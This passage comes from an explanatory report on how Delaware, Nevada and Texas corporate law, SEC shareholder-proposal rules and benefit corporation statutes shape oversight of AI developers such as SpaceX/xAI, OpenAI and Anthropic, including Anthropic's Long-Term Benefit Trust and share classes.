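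SOC's letter was a request to a regulator. SOC owned no SpaceX stock, so it had no claim of its own to bring. The SEC declined to comment on the letter. SOC had already written on May 6 to ask for scrutiny of SpaceX's dealings with xAI and Tesla, according to Accounting Today's *SpaceX financials flagged as concern to SEC*. Two former OpenAI employees and a group of nonprofits addressed safety more directly in a separate letter to investors, warning that xAI's poor safety record created "unpriced risks" for SpaceX, according to Encode, an AI policy group. The SEC can require a company to correct a misleading account of such risks, but it has no power to judge whether the company's models are safe enough to release.

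### Why inspection often decides a suit

Directors rarely disclose that they ignored a warning, but a shareholder who sues on a Delaware company's behalf must state specific facts about what they did before the court lets her demand documents or question anyone under oath. She can look for those facts first by inspecting the company's records. The shareholder in *Marchand* had obtained Blue Bell's board minutes, and his case depended on their showing no regular discussion of food safety.

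Section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute lets a shareholder with even a single share inspect a company's books and records if she has a proper purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if she can show a "credible basis" for suspecting it. According to the law firm Cooley (2025), Delaware courts had gradually extended this right before 2025 from formal board papers to emails and text messages, some of them years old. Cooley describes the resulting demands as burdensome and growing in number.

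SB 21, the Delaware law that also protected conflicted deals, replaced this flexible approach with a list. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the list consists of formal corporate documents, including the charter, the bylaws, board and committee minutes, the last three years of shareholder meeting minutes, and the materials directors received in connection with the actions they took. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) points out that the list does not include informal email. The new limits apply to demands made after February 17, 2025, according to Goodwin (2025).

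A shareholder can get more in two ways. If the company kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, which might be an email. She can also obtain other specific records if she shows a compelling need for them and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are essential to her purpose. This is difficult because she usually has to prove the importance of a document she has never seen.

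Inspection can also help the company. Kennedys explains that the inspected documents count as part of any later complaint, so a shareholder cannot quote one alarming line and leave out the page showing how the directors dealt with the problem. According to Mondaq, shareholders also cannot use section 220 to gather material for a federal securities suit, because federal law delays access to documents in those cases until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

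Nevada gives shareholders much less access to company records. Someone who has owned stock for six months, or who holds 5% of it, can see the charter, the bylaws and the list of shareholders. Seeing financial records requires a 15% stake, which would be worth $165 billion at a company valued at $1.1 trillion, as Anthropic was at its IPO. A listed company that is up to date with its SEC reports doesn't have to show its financial records even to those shareholders. Neither provision gives shareholders a right to see board minutes. The law firm Akin overlooks these limits when it calls Nevada's inspection rules similar to Delaware's in a guide for investors.

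In Texas, a shareholder who has owned stock for six months or holds 5% of it can inspect relevant minutes and other books and records for a proper purpose. SB 29 excludes emails, text messages and social media posts unless they carry out a corporate action, such as a director's emailed consent to a board resolution. A listed company can also refuse a demand it reasonably connects with an active or pending derivative suit that the shareholder has brought or is expected to bring. Courts will have to decide how broadly this exception applies, since almost any request to investigate the board could precede a suit. People who bought SpaceX shares on the first day of trading will reach six months of ownership on December 12, 2026.

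Suppose a shareholder suspects that a listed AI developer released a model after it failed a safety test on biological weapons. The table shows what information she could probably obtain.

| Record | Delaware | Nevada | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum holding | One share | Six months' ownership or 5% for the basic papers | Six months' ownership or 5% |
| Minutes of the meeting that approved the release | Yes | No statutory right | Yes, unless the company connects the demand with a suit |
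| Safety report the directors read before approving it | Yes | No statutory right | Probably, on the same condition |
| Email to the chief executive about the failed test | Only with a compelling need and strong proof | No statutory right | No |
| Safety concerns sent to directors who took no action on them | Uncertain | No statutory right | Uncertain |

The last row could include the quarterly safety concerns that directors receive under SB 53. Delaware's list covers materials connected with actions the board took. If the directors did nothing about a concern, the company could argue that the list doesn't cover the document, even though their inaction is what the shareholder wants to investigate.

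Companies have a fair complaint about the old system, under which a demand backed by modest evidence could lead to a search of years of messages. The new rules make the quality of the board's records more important. A board that discusses safety in detail and keeps honest minutes leaves a clear record for shareholders in Delaware and Texas. If the chief executive handled every warning by email and never told the board, a shareholder in either state might learn only that the minutes don't mention the warnings. In Delaware, that omission could still support a claim that the directors had failed to set up a reporting system.

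### The federal rule on proposals

Shareholders who cannot see the evidence can propose that the company publish it. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, an investor can have a proposal of up to 500 words included in the materials a listed company sends all its shareholders before the annual meeting. The investor must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that wins a majority, though this may annoy the shareholders who elect it.

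Companies can exclude shareholder proposals for several reasons, including that they concern "ordinary business" such as product decisions. For decades, companies asked the SEC's staff whether it agreed with an exclusion. In January 2024 the staff rejected Apple's attempt to exclude a proposal by the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, for a report on the company's use of AI. The proposal won about 37.5% of the vote the next month.

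The SEC staff would no longer settle that dispute. In November 2025 they stopped judging nearly all such requests, and in August 2026 they stopped answering them altogether, as the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) announced. The rule still binds companies, but an investor who thinks a company has broken it must negotiate or sue. When AT&T excluded a proposal asking for workforce data, several New York pension funds sued, and the company soon agreed to include the proposal.

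Companies did not exclude proposals en masse, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). Shareholders submitted 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19% fewer than the year before, and 398 went to a vote. Social proposals fell by about a third, while corporate governance proposals rose by about 21%. Investors may have avoided subjects that companies could exclude more easily. A request for a report on AI safety is easier to exclude than a request for equal voting rights.

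### How AI proposals fare

Shareholder proposals about AI usually ask for a report or closer board oversight. About 36% of the votes at Microsoft in December 2024 supported a report on how the company obtains its training data. Apple's shareholders rejected a similar request in February 2025, and Alphabet's rejected the proposal on board oversight of AI in June 2026. Average support for environmental and social proposals fell from 28.5% in 2022 to 12.9% in 2025, according to figures SEC chairman Paul Atkins cited in *Keynote Address by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Company Appeal* (2025).

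Super-voting shares make these totals hard to compare between companies. Apple and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so a proposal that he opposed and that won 20% of the total would have had the support of about half of the other votes.

Low vote totals can also keep a subject off later ballots. Under Rule 14a-8, a company can exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject if shareholders have voted on it at least three times in the past five years and the latest vote was held within the past three years and received less than 25% support. The table shows how hard it would be to reach 25% if every share were voted and the controlling holders voted against.

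| Company | Controlling holders' votes | Highest possible support from everyone else | Share of the other votes needed to reach 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | None | 100% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50% |
| Alphabet | 52.7% | 47.3% | 53% |
| Meta | 60.6% | 39.4% | 63% |
| SpaceX | 82.4% | 17.6% | Impossible |

SpaceX could therefore exclude a fourth request for an independent audit of xAI's models even if every public investor had supported the first three.

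### The threshold in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1057*, which took effect in September 2025, lets listed companies that are headquartered in Texas or listed on a Texas exchange set a much higher minimum shareholding for submitting proposals by adopting the new rules in their governing documents. An investor then needs $1 million of voting stock or 3% of the voting shares, whichever is less, and must hold it from six months before the meeting until the meeting ends. The rules do not apply to director nominations.

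SpaceX shareholders face this requirement, Sen, Kerber and McGee report for Reuters. At the IPO price of $135, $1 million bought about 7,400 shares. The $1 million minimum is 40 times the largest federal minimum, but far below the $53 billion stake needed for a derivative suit. A pension fund could easily propose an AI safety audit at SpaceX, while most individual investors could not.

The investor must also solicit support from the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. At a company with scattered ownership, this could require an expensive campaign. At SpaceX, nobody can reach 67% without asking Musk, and asking him alone would appear to be enough.

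It is unclear whether a company can apply the Texas minimum while Rule 14a-8 remains in force. Federal law normally prevails over conflicting state law, and some lawyers have questioned whether a state can raise the ownership requirement. Atkins thinks it can, because the federal rule lets companies exclude a proposal that is not a "proper subject" for shareholders under the law of the domicile. In his view, a proposal from someone who does not meet the Texas requirement fails that test.

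### Whether Delaware law allows advisory proposals

Atkins has used the same clause to question advisory proposals at Delaware companies. Delaware's statute gives shareholders no right to vote on a resolution that only makes a request. He argues that if the company's charter and bylaws do not grant that right either, the proposal is not a proper subject and the company can leave it out. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, expressed a similar view of the state's law in 2007, when he told an SEC meeting that Delaware shareholders "vote on real things."

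Brett McDonnell, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, replies in *Rule 14a-8 Permits Precatory Proposals* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that Delaware law does not forbid these votes. The two sides disagree about whether a subject is "proper" only when shareholders have a right to vote on it, or whenever the law permits a vote. McDonnell takes the second view, which fits the word's ordinary meaning better and matches the SEC's long practice of presuming that advisory proposals are proper unless the company shows otherwise.

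Delaware's highest court has not decided whether an advisory proposal on a topic outside corporate governance is a proper subject for shareholder action, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). A request for a report on dangerous AI capabilities would raise that question. In 2008 the court held that a proposed bylaw on reimbursing the costs of board elections was a proper subject because it concerned how shareholders elect directors. The SEC had asked the court to rule in that case, and the court answered within 20 days. The SEC can also ask it directly about advisory proposals.

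No company asked the SEC's staff to approve an exclusion on this ground in the 2025–2026 season. If the argument succeeded, it would apply to Delaware corporations such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic, but would not settle the matter for Microsoft or for Apple, a California corporation.

### If the SEC abolishes the rule

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, argues that Congress never authorized the agency to decide which subjects deserve a shareholder vote, and that this decision belongs to the state where a company is domiciled. He hopes that competition for incorporations will encourage states to develop their own rules. State statutes do not currently address whether advisory proposals are proper, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline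 Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026). The firm expects the commissioners, all Republican appointees, to approve the plan and opponents to challenge it in court.

The public comment period closed on November 20. A&O Shearman thinks the change is unlikely to affect the 2027 season, but *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), which calls for Congress to intervene, warns that the final vote could come before that season.

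Without the rule, an investor could still send materials to other shareholders at her own expense, if state law and the company's bylaws let her raise the subject. A second SEC proposal would make it harder for her to win the vote. Many shareholders return the company's voting card and let the directors vote for them on anything it does not list. Under the SEC's proposal, the company could use those votes against an investor's measure it had left off the card, unless the shareholder ticked a box to prevent it. Atkins says the box gives shareholders a choice they lack today, while McRitchie objects that the company would treat silence as consent.

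The SEC expects abolition to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. Atkins complains that a few activists dominate the process. EIN Presswire's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* reports that one person was behind about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote in the 2025–2026 season, and that only 8% of his proposals won a majority.

McRitchie replies that the SEC put no dollar value on the benefits. He cites a study by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe in which passing a governance proposal is associated with a 1.3% rise in a company's share price beyond what the market would predict. McDonnell finds this kind of research persuasive because it compares companies where a proposal barely passed with companies where one barely failed, which are otherwise likely to be similar. But AI proposals seldom come close to 50% of the vote, and a higher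 share price does not show that a company has become safer. The better argument for AI proposals is that, for less than the cost of one engineer, a company has to explain its position on a risk to all its shareholders, and the board learns how many of them are worried.

Some commenters told the SEC that investors might sue more often if it eliminated the shareholder proposal rule (Corso 2026, *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits*). But few SpaceX investors would own enough stock to bring a derivative suit.

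## What benefit corporation laws require in Delaware, Nevada and Texas

Directors of an ordinary corporation are allowed to protect the public from a dangerous AI model, but directors of a benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, must weigh the public's interests alongside profit. xAI's directors had a similar duty under Nevada law for about a year. The duty is weaker than it sounds because the public has no right to enforce it in Delaware, Nevada or Texas.

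### How the form differs from a nonprofit or a B Corp

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public benefit. It can still pay dividends and sell shares. A nonprofit may not distribute profits to private owners and must put any surplus back into its mission, as Lawfare explains.

Benefit corporations are also easy to confuse with B Corps. A B Corp is a company of any legal form certified by B Lab, a nonprofit with its own social and environmental standards, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026).

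An ordinary company can announce a mission without changing its legal form. Google included the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 IPO prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). A benefit corporation states its purpose in its charter, which the board cannot amend without a shareholder vote.

More than 40 states have benefit corporation laws. Few listed companies use the form, and those that do, such as the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. The Grunin Center at New York University's law school confirmed nearly 7,000 benefit corporations nationwide but could find no complete public list for Delaware, Nevada or Texas. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which companies have the status or notice when one gives it up.

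### What directors must weigh

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The statute doesn't set the weight of each interest. A board could claim to have balanced all three whether it delayed a medical model for six months to finish safety tests or released it immediately because patients needed it.

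Texas adopted nearly the same duty in 2017, as part of the Texas Legislature's *Business Organizations Code*.

Nevada's law dates from 2013 and is broader. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Benefit Corporations* (2026), every benefit corporation must pursue a "general public benefit," meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole, measured against an independent organization's standard. Directors must consider how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment. They need not give any of these priority unless the company has stated that it will put a specific benefit first. This duty to "consider" seems weaker than the duty to "balance" in Delaware and Texas, since directors could discuss a danger to the public, record the discussion and go ahead. The difference may be small in practice because directors in those two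 states have so much discretion in how they balance interests.

### How the laws protect directors

In Delaware and Texas, directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Suppose a board read a report that its new model could help someone make a pathogen, questioned the safety team, and released the model because the revenue would pay for better safety research. A court would probably find that the decision met this test, even if many people thought it wrong.

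Delaware adds more protection for directors who fail the test. Unless they had a conflict of interest, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the usual charter clause protects them from damages. A company can choose a stricter rule in its charter. In Texas, directors have this protection only if the company adds it to its charter.

In Nevada, neither a benefit corporation nor its directors owe damages if the company fails to produce a public benefit. A successful plaintiff could ask the court to order the company to comply and, if the company had no justification for its failure, to award legal expenses.

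### What the company must report

Delaware and Texas require benefit corporations to report to their shareholders at least every two years. The report must describe the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, and the facts and an assessment of how well the company met those objectives. Because the board chooses the objectives and standards, an AI developer could measure its success by the number of safety papers it published and leave out the safety tests its models failed. The company does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

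Nevada's reporting rules are the strictest of the three, although its liability rules are among the most protective of directors. A company must report every year and post the report on its website, but the posted version may omit directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. The board must state whether the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose. The company can assess its own compliance if it uses an outside organization's standard, and nobody has to audit the result. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote incorrectly that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance each year.

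### Who can enforce the duty

A shareholder in an ordinary Delaware corporation needs only one share to bring a derivative suit, but the legislature set a minimum holding for benefit corporations, according to H2O, a library of open legal casebooks. Plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less.

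Anthropic's IPO therefore made this duty much easier to enforce. At the IPO valuation of about $1.1 trillion, a 2% stake was worth $22 billion, but plaintiffs now need only $2 million of stock. OpenAI is still private, so its plaintiffs still need 2%. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion.

Texas sets the same minimum shareholdings for derivative suits to enforce the duty. These might conflict with a separate Texas law that lets a listed company require plaintiffs to own up to 3% of its shares. The benefit corporation provisions prevail in a conflict, so owning $2 million in shares would probably be enough. But the company could argue that the rules don't conflict, because a plaintiff who owns 3% satisfies both. If the lower minimum applied, shareholders of a listed Texas benefit corporation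 might find it easier to sue over neglect of the public than over self-dealing.

In Nevada, a shareholder must own at least 2% of a class of shares to sue on the company's behalf, and there is no $2 million alternative. Directors, anyone who owns at least 5% of the company's parent, and anyone the charter or bylaws authorize can also sue.

Neither Delaware's nor Nevada's benefit corporation law gives the attorney general the right to sue a company for straying from its mission. Section 78B.190 of Nevada's law lists the only people who can bring these suits, and the attorney general is not among them. Nevada's attorney general could sue only if the company's charter or bylaws allowed it, or under another law, such as one against consumer fraud. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wrongly stated in its July 2025 comparison of AI companies that Nevada's attorney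 general could sue while Delaware's could not. This made xAI's promise to the public look easier to enforce than Anthropic's. The claim no longer appears in the institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026).

### Leaving the form

Of the three states, Delaware makes it easiest for a company to stop being a benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) contained special voting rules for this change, but the legislature removed them in 2020. The board now proposes an ordinary charter amendment, which normally needs a majority of the votes. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust add their own checks.

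A Nevada company can end its benefit corporation status, directly or through a merger, only with two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote. A founder who controlled the company through one class of super-voting shares would still need support from holders of the other classes. Texas requires two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote and gives shareholders who object the right to have the company buy their shares at an appraised price.

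| Provision | Delaware | Nevada | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors' duty | Balance profit, affected people's interests and the chosen benefit | Consider a list of interests and the company's general public benefit | Same as Delaware |
| Duty owed directly to the public | None | None | None |
| Report | Every two years | Every year | Every two years |
| Must the company publish it? | No | Yes, with some omissions | No |
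| Outside standard | Optional | Required, without an audit | Not required |
| Who can sue | Holders of 2%, or $2 million if less at a listed company | Holders of 2% of a class, directors, 5% owners of a parent, anyone the company authorizes | Holders of 2%, or $2 million if less at a listed company |
| Vote to leave | Usually a majority | Two-thirds of every class | Two-thirds, by class in some cases |

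### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

xAI began as an ordinary Nevada corporation on March 9, 2023. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal, still showed only ordinary for-profit articles on April 14. Apparently later that month, xAI amended its charter to become a benefit corporation. Its stated purpose, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, repeated Nevada's definition of a general public benefit, so xAI had promised what the law required of every benefit corporation and nothing specific about AI safety.

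The Information, a technology news site, later found xAI's benefit corporation status in a Nevada filing, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups*. By May 9, 2024, xAI had amended its charter again to become an ordinary corporation. Few people outside the company seem to have noticed until August 2025, when CNBC reported the change using the Nevada secretary of state's records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. LASST, a legal advocacy group, published its own account the same day.

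Meanwhile, xAI had joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission. In November 2024, six months after giving up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation, xAI still described itself as one in that case. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, repeated the description on May 22, 2025, in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025). According to a footnote, the plaintiffs left most of the earlier complaint unchanged under a court order, which may be why the error remained. CNBC reported that Toberoff seemed unaware that xAI had given up the status. OpenAI's lawyers may not have known either, since their counterclaims that April also called xAI a public benefit corporation (OpenAI, 2025).

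xAI is not known to have produced a benefit report. Nevada law gave the company 120 days after the end of its fiscal year to send one to shareholders, unless it sent them another annual report at a different time. If xAI's fiscal year matched the calendar year, its 2023 report was due on April 29, 2024, at most ten days before it gave up its benefit corporation status. A director, or a shareholder with 2% of a class of shares, could have sued over a missing report. A member of the public could have looked for the report on xAI's website but could not have sued to get it.

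If xAI followed the law when it gave up its benefit corporation status, holders of two-thirds of every class of shares approved the change. Its largest investors therefore presumably knew about it long before the public did. xAI's reasons are unclear.

A month after the change, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. In August 2025, the turbines still lacked the pollution controls that xAI and its supplier had promised. Keeping benefit status might not have stopped the turbines, although MediaPost connects them to its loss. Nevada's law would have required directors to consider the neighborhood and the environment, but they could have done so and still run the turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, accused xAI of violating the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters.

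### A high bid from a buyer the board distrusts

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explains the purpose of benefit corporations with an example based on Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. In his example, Twitter's directors think Musk is the wrong person to control an important place for public debate, but he offers far more than their advisers believe the company is worth. Gadinis told ABC News that refusing the offer would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders. A benefit corporation's directors could also consider the public's interests.

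Delaware law gives an ordinary board a little more freedom to reject a bid than this suggests. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), directors must seek the best price reasonably available once they have decided to sell control of the company. Until then, they can reject a bid if they honestly believe the company is worth more in the long run. Twitter's directors in the example could not easily argue that, because their own advisers had told them the bid was far above the company's value. Their real objection was the harm Musk might do to public debate, and an ordinary Delaware board would have trouble defending a refusal on that ground alone.

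Suppose a buyer offers $160 a share for a listed AI developer whose stock trades at $100, and the directors believe the buyer would remove the safeguards that stop its models from helping people build weapons. If the developer were a Delaware or Texas benefit corporation, its directors could refuse the offer to protect the public. Shareholders who sued would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have refused. Nevada law expressly lets directors consider a bidder's past, stated and potential conduct. Directors of ordinary Nevada corporations can already consider society's interests, so benefit corporation status probably adds more freedom in Delaware than in Nevada.

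The same rules would protect the directors if they accepted the bid. They could reason that shareholders would gain a great deal and that the buyer had promised to keep the safety team. A director with $50 million of stock would gain $30 million from the sale, but Delaware law does not treat stock ownership alone as a conflict of interest.

The benefit corporation form also does not guarantee that a refusal would last. Shareholders who wanted the money could elect new directors, unless someone else controlled the board. In Delaware, a buyer with a majority of the votes and a friendly board could then drop the benefit status.

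### What the public could do about a bad decision

Suppose the directors of a Delaware benefit corporation release an AI model after discussing its dangers for five minutes, and a user makes a pathogen with its help. A woman who falls ill in the outbreak is one of the people whose interests the directors had to balance, but she cannot sue them for balancing badly because the statute rules out any duty to her on that basis. She would have no better claim under Nevada or Texas law.

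She might have a claim as a shareholder. If the company were listed, she and 1,999 other people who had each held $1,000 of stock since before the decision could together meet the $2 million minimum. A court might find that the directors were uninformed because they discussed the decision for five minutes, but the usual charter clause would protect them from damages. The court might order the board to consider the public's interests properly, which would be useful before the release but would do little for someone already ill.

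She would do better to sue the company under injury law, as she could an ordinary corporation. A state attorney general could also act if the company had deceived consumers about its mission. OpenAI answers to attorneys general in another way, because a nonprofit controls it.

### Freedom for directors or protection for the public

Gadinis (2026) argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that the benefit corporation form widens directors' freedom without telling them how to use it. A board could, for example, delay a profitable model for a year on safety grounds with less fear of a shareholder suit. But Lawfare notes that the business judgment rule already gives directors of ordinary corporations considerable leeway. The form therefore helps most in cases like the takeover bid, where directors cannot plausibly claim that protecting the public will also benefit shareholders.

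Critics doubt that directors will use their discretion to benefit the public. Jones (2026), in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, thinks people who can choose between altruism and profit will usually choose profit. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of benefit corporation status "ethics-washing" that helps them avoid closer oversight. It cites xAI as an example, although xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. The mistake supports the critics' argument, because it shows that xAI still had some of the reputation of a benefit corporation after it had given up the legal duties.

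A dispute over military contracts in early 2026 showed how differently two benefit corporations can behave. The US Department of War wanted broad discretion over how it used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed an agreement that it said had stronger safeguards than any earlier contract for classified work. The Grunin Center concluded that the benefit corporation form had not constrained the companies in this case. Both boards could probably have defended their decisions as a reasonable balance. People who disliked OpenAI's deal responded as customers, and removals of ChatGPT from iPhones rose by 295% within days.

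The critics are right that these laws cannot force a board to protect the public, but they do make it safer for a board that wants to. The benefit corporation form is therefore most useful when the people who choose the directors care about more than profit. Legislators could strengthen the laws by letting attorneys general enforce the balancing duty. A Nevada company could already amend its charter to give a safety group or a public official the right to sue.

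## Anthropic's trust and founder control under Delaware law

Benefit corporation law permits directors to protect the public, but whether they do so depends largely on who elects them. Delaware lets each company set the rules for electing directors in its charter. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects four of the seven directors, while the seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes through a single share. Anthropic and its lawyers wrote this arrangement and could have written a very different one under the same Delaware law.

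### What Delaware lets a charter do

Under Delaware's corporate statute, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Section 151 lets a charter create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting power, and section 141(d) lets it give one class the right to elect particular directors. A company can therefore issue a share that brings its holder no financial return but lets them choose who sits on the board. Venture capital funds have long relied on the same rules to get board seats in return for their investment.

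A trust can hold such a share. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Courts traditionally rejected trusts without beneficiaries unless their purpose was charitable, because nobody could enforce them. Delaware changed that rule in section 3556 of its trust statute, which allows trusts that serve a stated purpose and have no individual beneficiaries, known as purpose trusts.

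Anthropic used this statute to create its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the arrangement as the company's outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's own, and trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A Delaware trust institution serves alongside the voting trustees, with narrow administrative powers meant to keep the trust subject to Delaware law and courts.

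### The five classes of stock

Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each in its November 2026 IPO and raised about $81.3 billion before its banks exercised an option to sell more shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*. The public could buy only Class A shares. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe the other four classes based on the IPO filing.

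| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
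| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. If no majority of them agrees, the share follows the split among Class A votes. The founders also own Class A stock. Financial Express puts each founder's votes from that stock at 1.6% of the total, so the seven cast about 61% when they all agree. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and new share issues will dilute what remains, but neither affects the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote.

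The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on KSL. This would slow down anyone trying to replace directors through shareholder votes. The trust's share has no expiration date. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole arrangement could obstruct a merger or tender offer it does not want, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

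The trust has seats for five voting trustees, one of which was vacant when the company filed for its IPO in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, whereas the original trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

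### How many directors the trust really chooses

Most reports say the trust picks four of the seven board members. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) adds that the founders effectively control the other three seats. But thezvi calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) explains why, citing Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who says a committee the founders control can help overrule one of the trust's picks.

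These accounts are compatible. The trust elects four directors, but the founders have some say over one of them, so the trustees can freely choose only three, one short of a majority.

Suppose the trustees want the board to hold back a model that the founders want to release. The three directors the trust chose without restriction vote to wait, and the founders' three vote to release it. The remaining director casts the deciding vote, and the founders' committee may have been able to veto the trustees' choice for that seat.

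The trust has also appointed a founder to the board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter 2026) lists four trust-appointed directors as of April 2026: Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps, Vas Narasimhan and Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders. That month Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given the trust's directors a majority, as Kingston notes in an online discussion of the trust. Without Amodei, they would have had three seats. The trustees may have had good reasons to choose a founder who shares the mission, but she seems unlikely to side with them against the other six founders.

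Amodei also sits on the board's nominating and corporate governance committee, where he helps vet directors. Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows a founder to hold this seat, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust has the formal right to elect most of the board.

The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves and would have to elect directors willing to do it. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was structuring the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that it could. Hadfield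 is probably right, because a majority of directors can ordinarily remove a chief executive, but a majority against Amodei will be hard to assemble while the founders stay united.

### How the trust could lose its power

Morley and colleagues describe three ways the trust or its powers could be changed before the listing. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority increased over time.

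Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* called the last route a "failsafe." The company considered the trust an experiment and thought its first design was unlikely to be right, but it also wanted the trust to become harder to undo as its models grew more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique, objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

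Outsiders had trouble checking the trust's terms because the trust agreement was private. Anyone could order the charter from Delaware, as was done for *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* to learn more about the trust. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter still described the required supermajority as unspecified.

Dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. Outside investors can therefore no longer end it by themselves, and any one founder can block dissolution. But if all seven founders want to end the trust, they need only a simple majority of the other votes, instead of the supermajority required before.

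Employees are probably important in that shareholder vote. thezvi writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees," and Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR much the same. If the founders' 50.1% counted in full, they would not need the employees. Most likely, the 50.1% does not count in this vote, but the employees' Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters, do.

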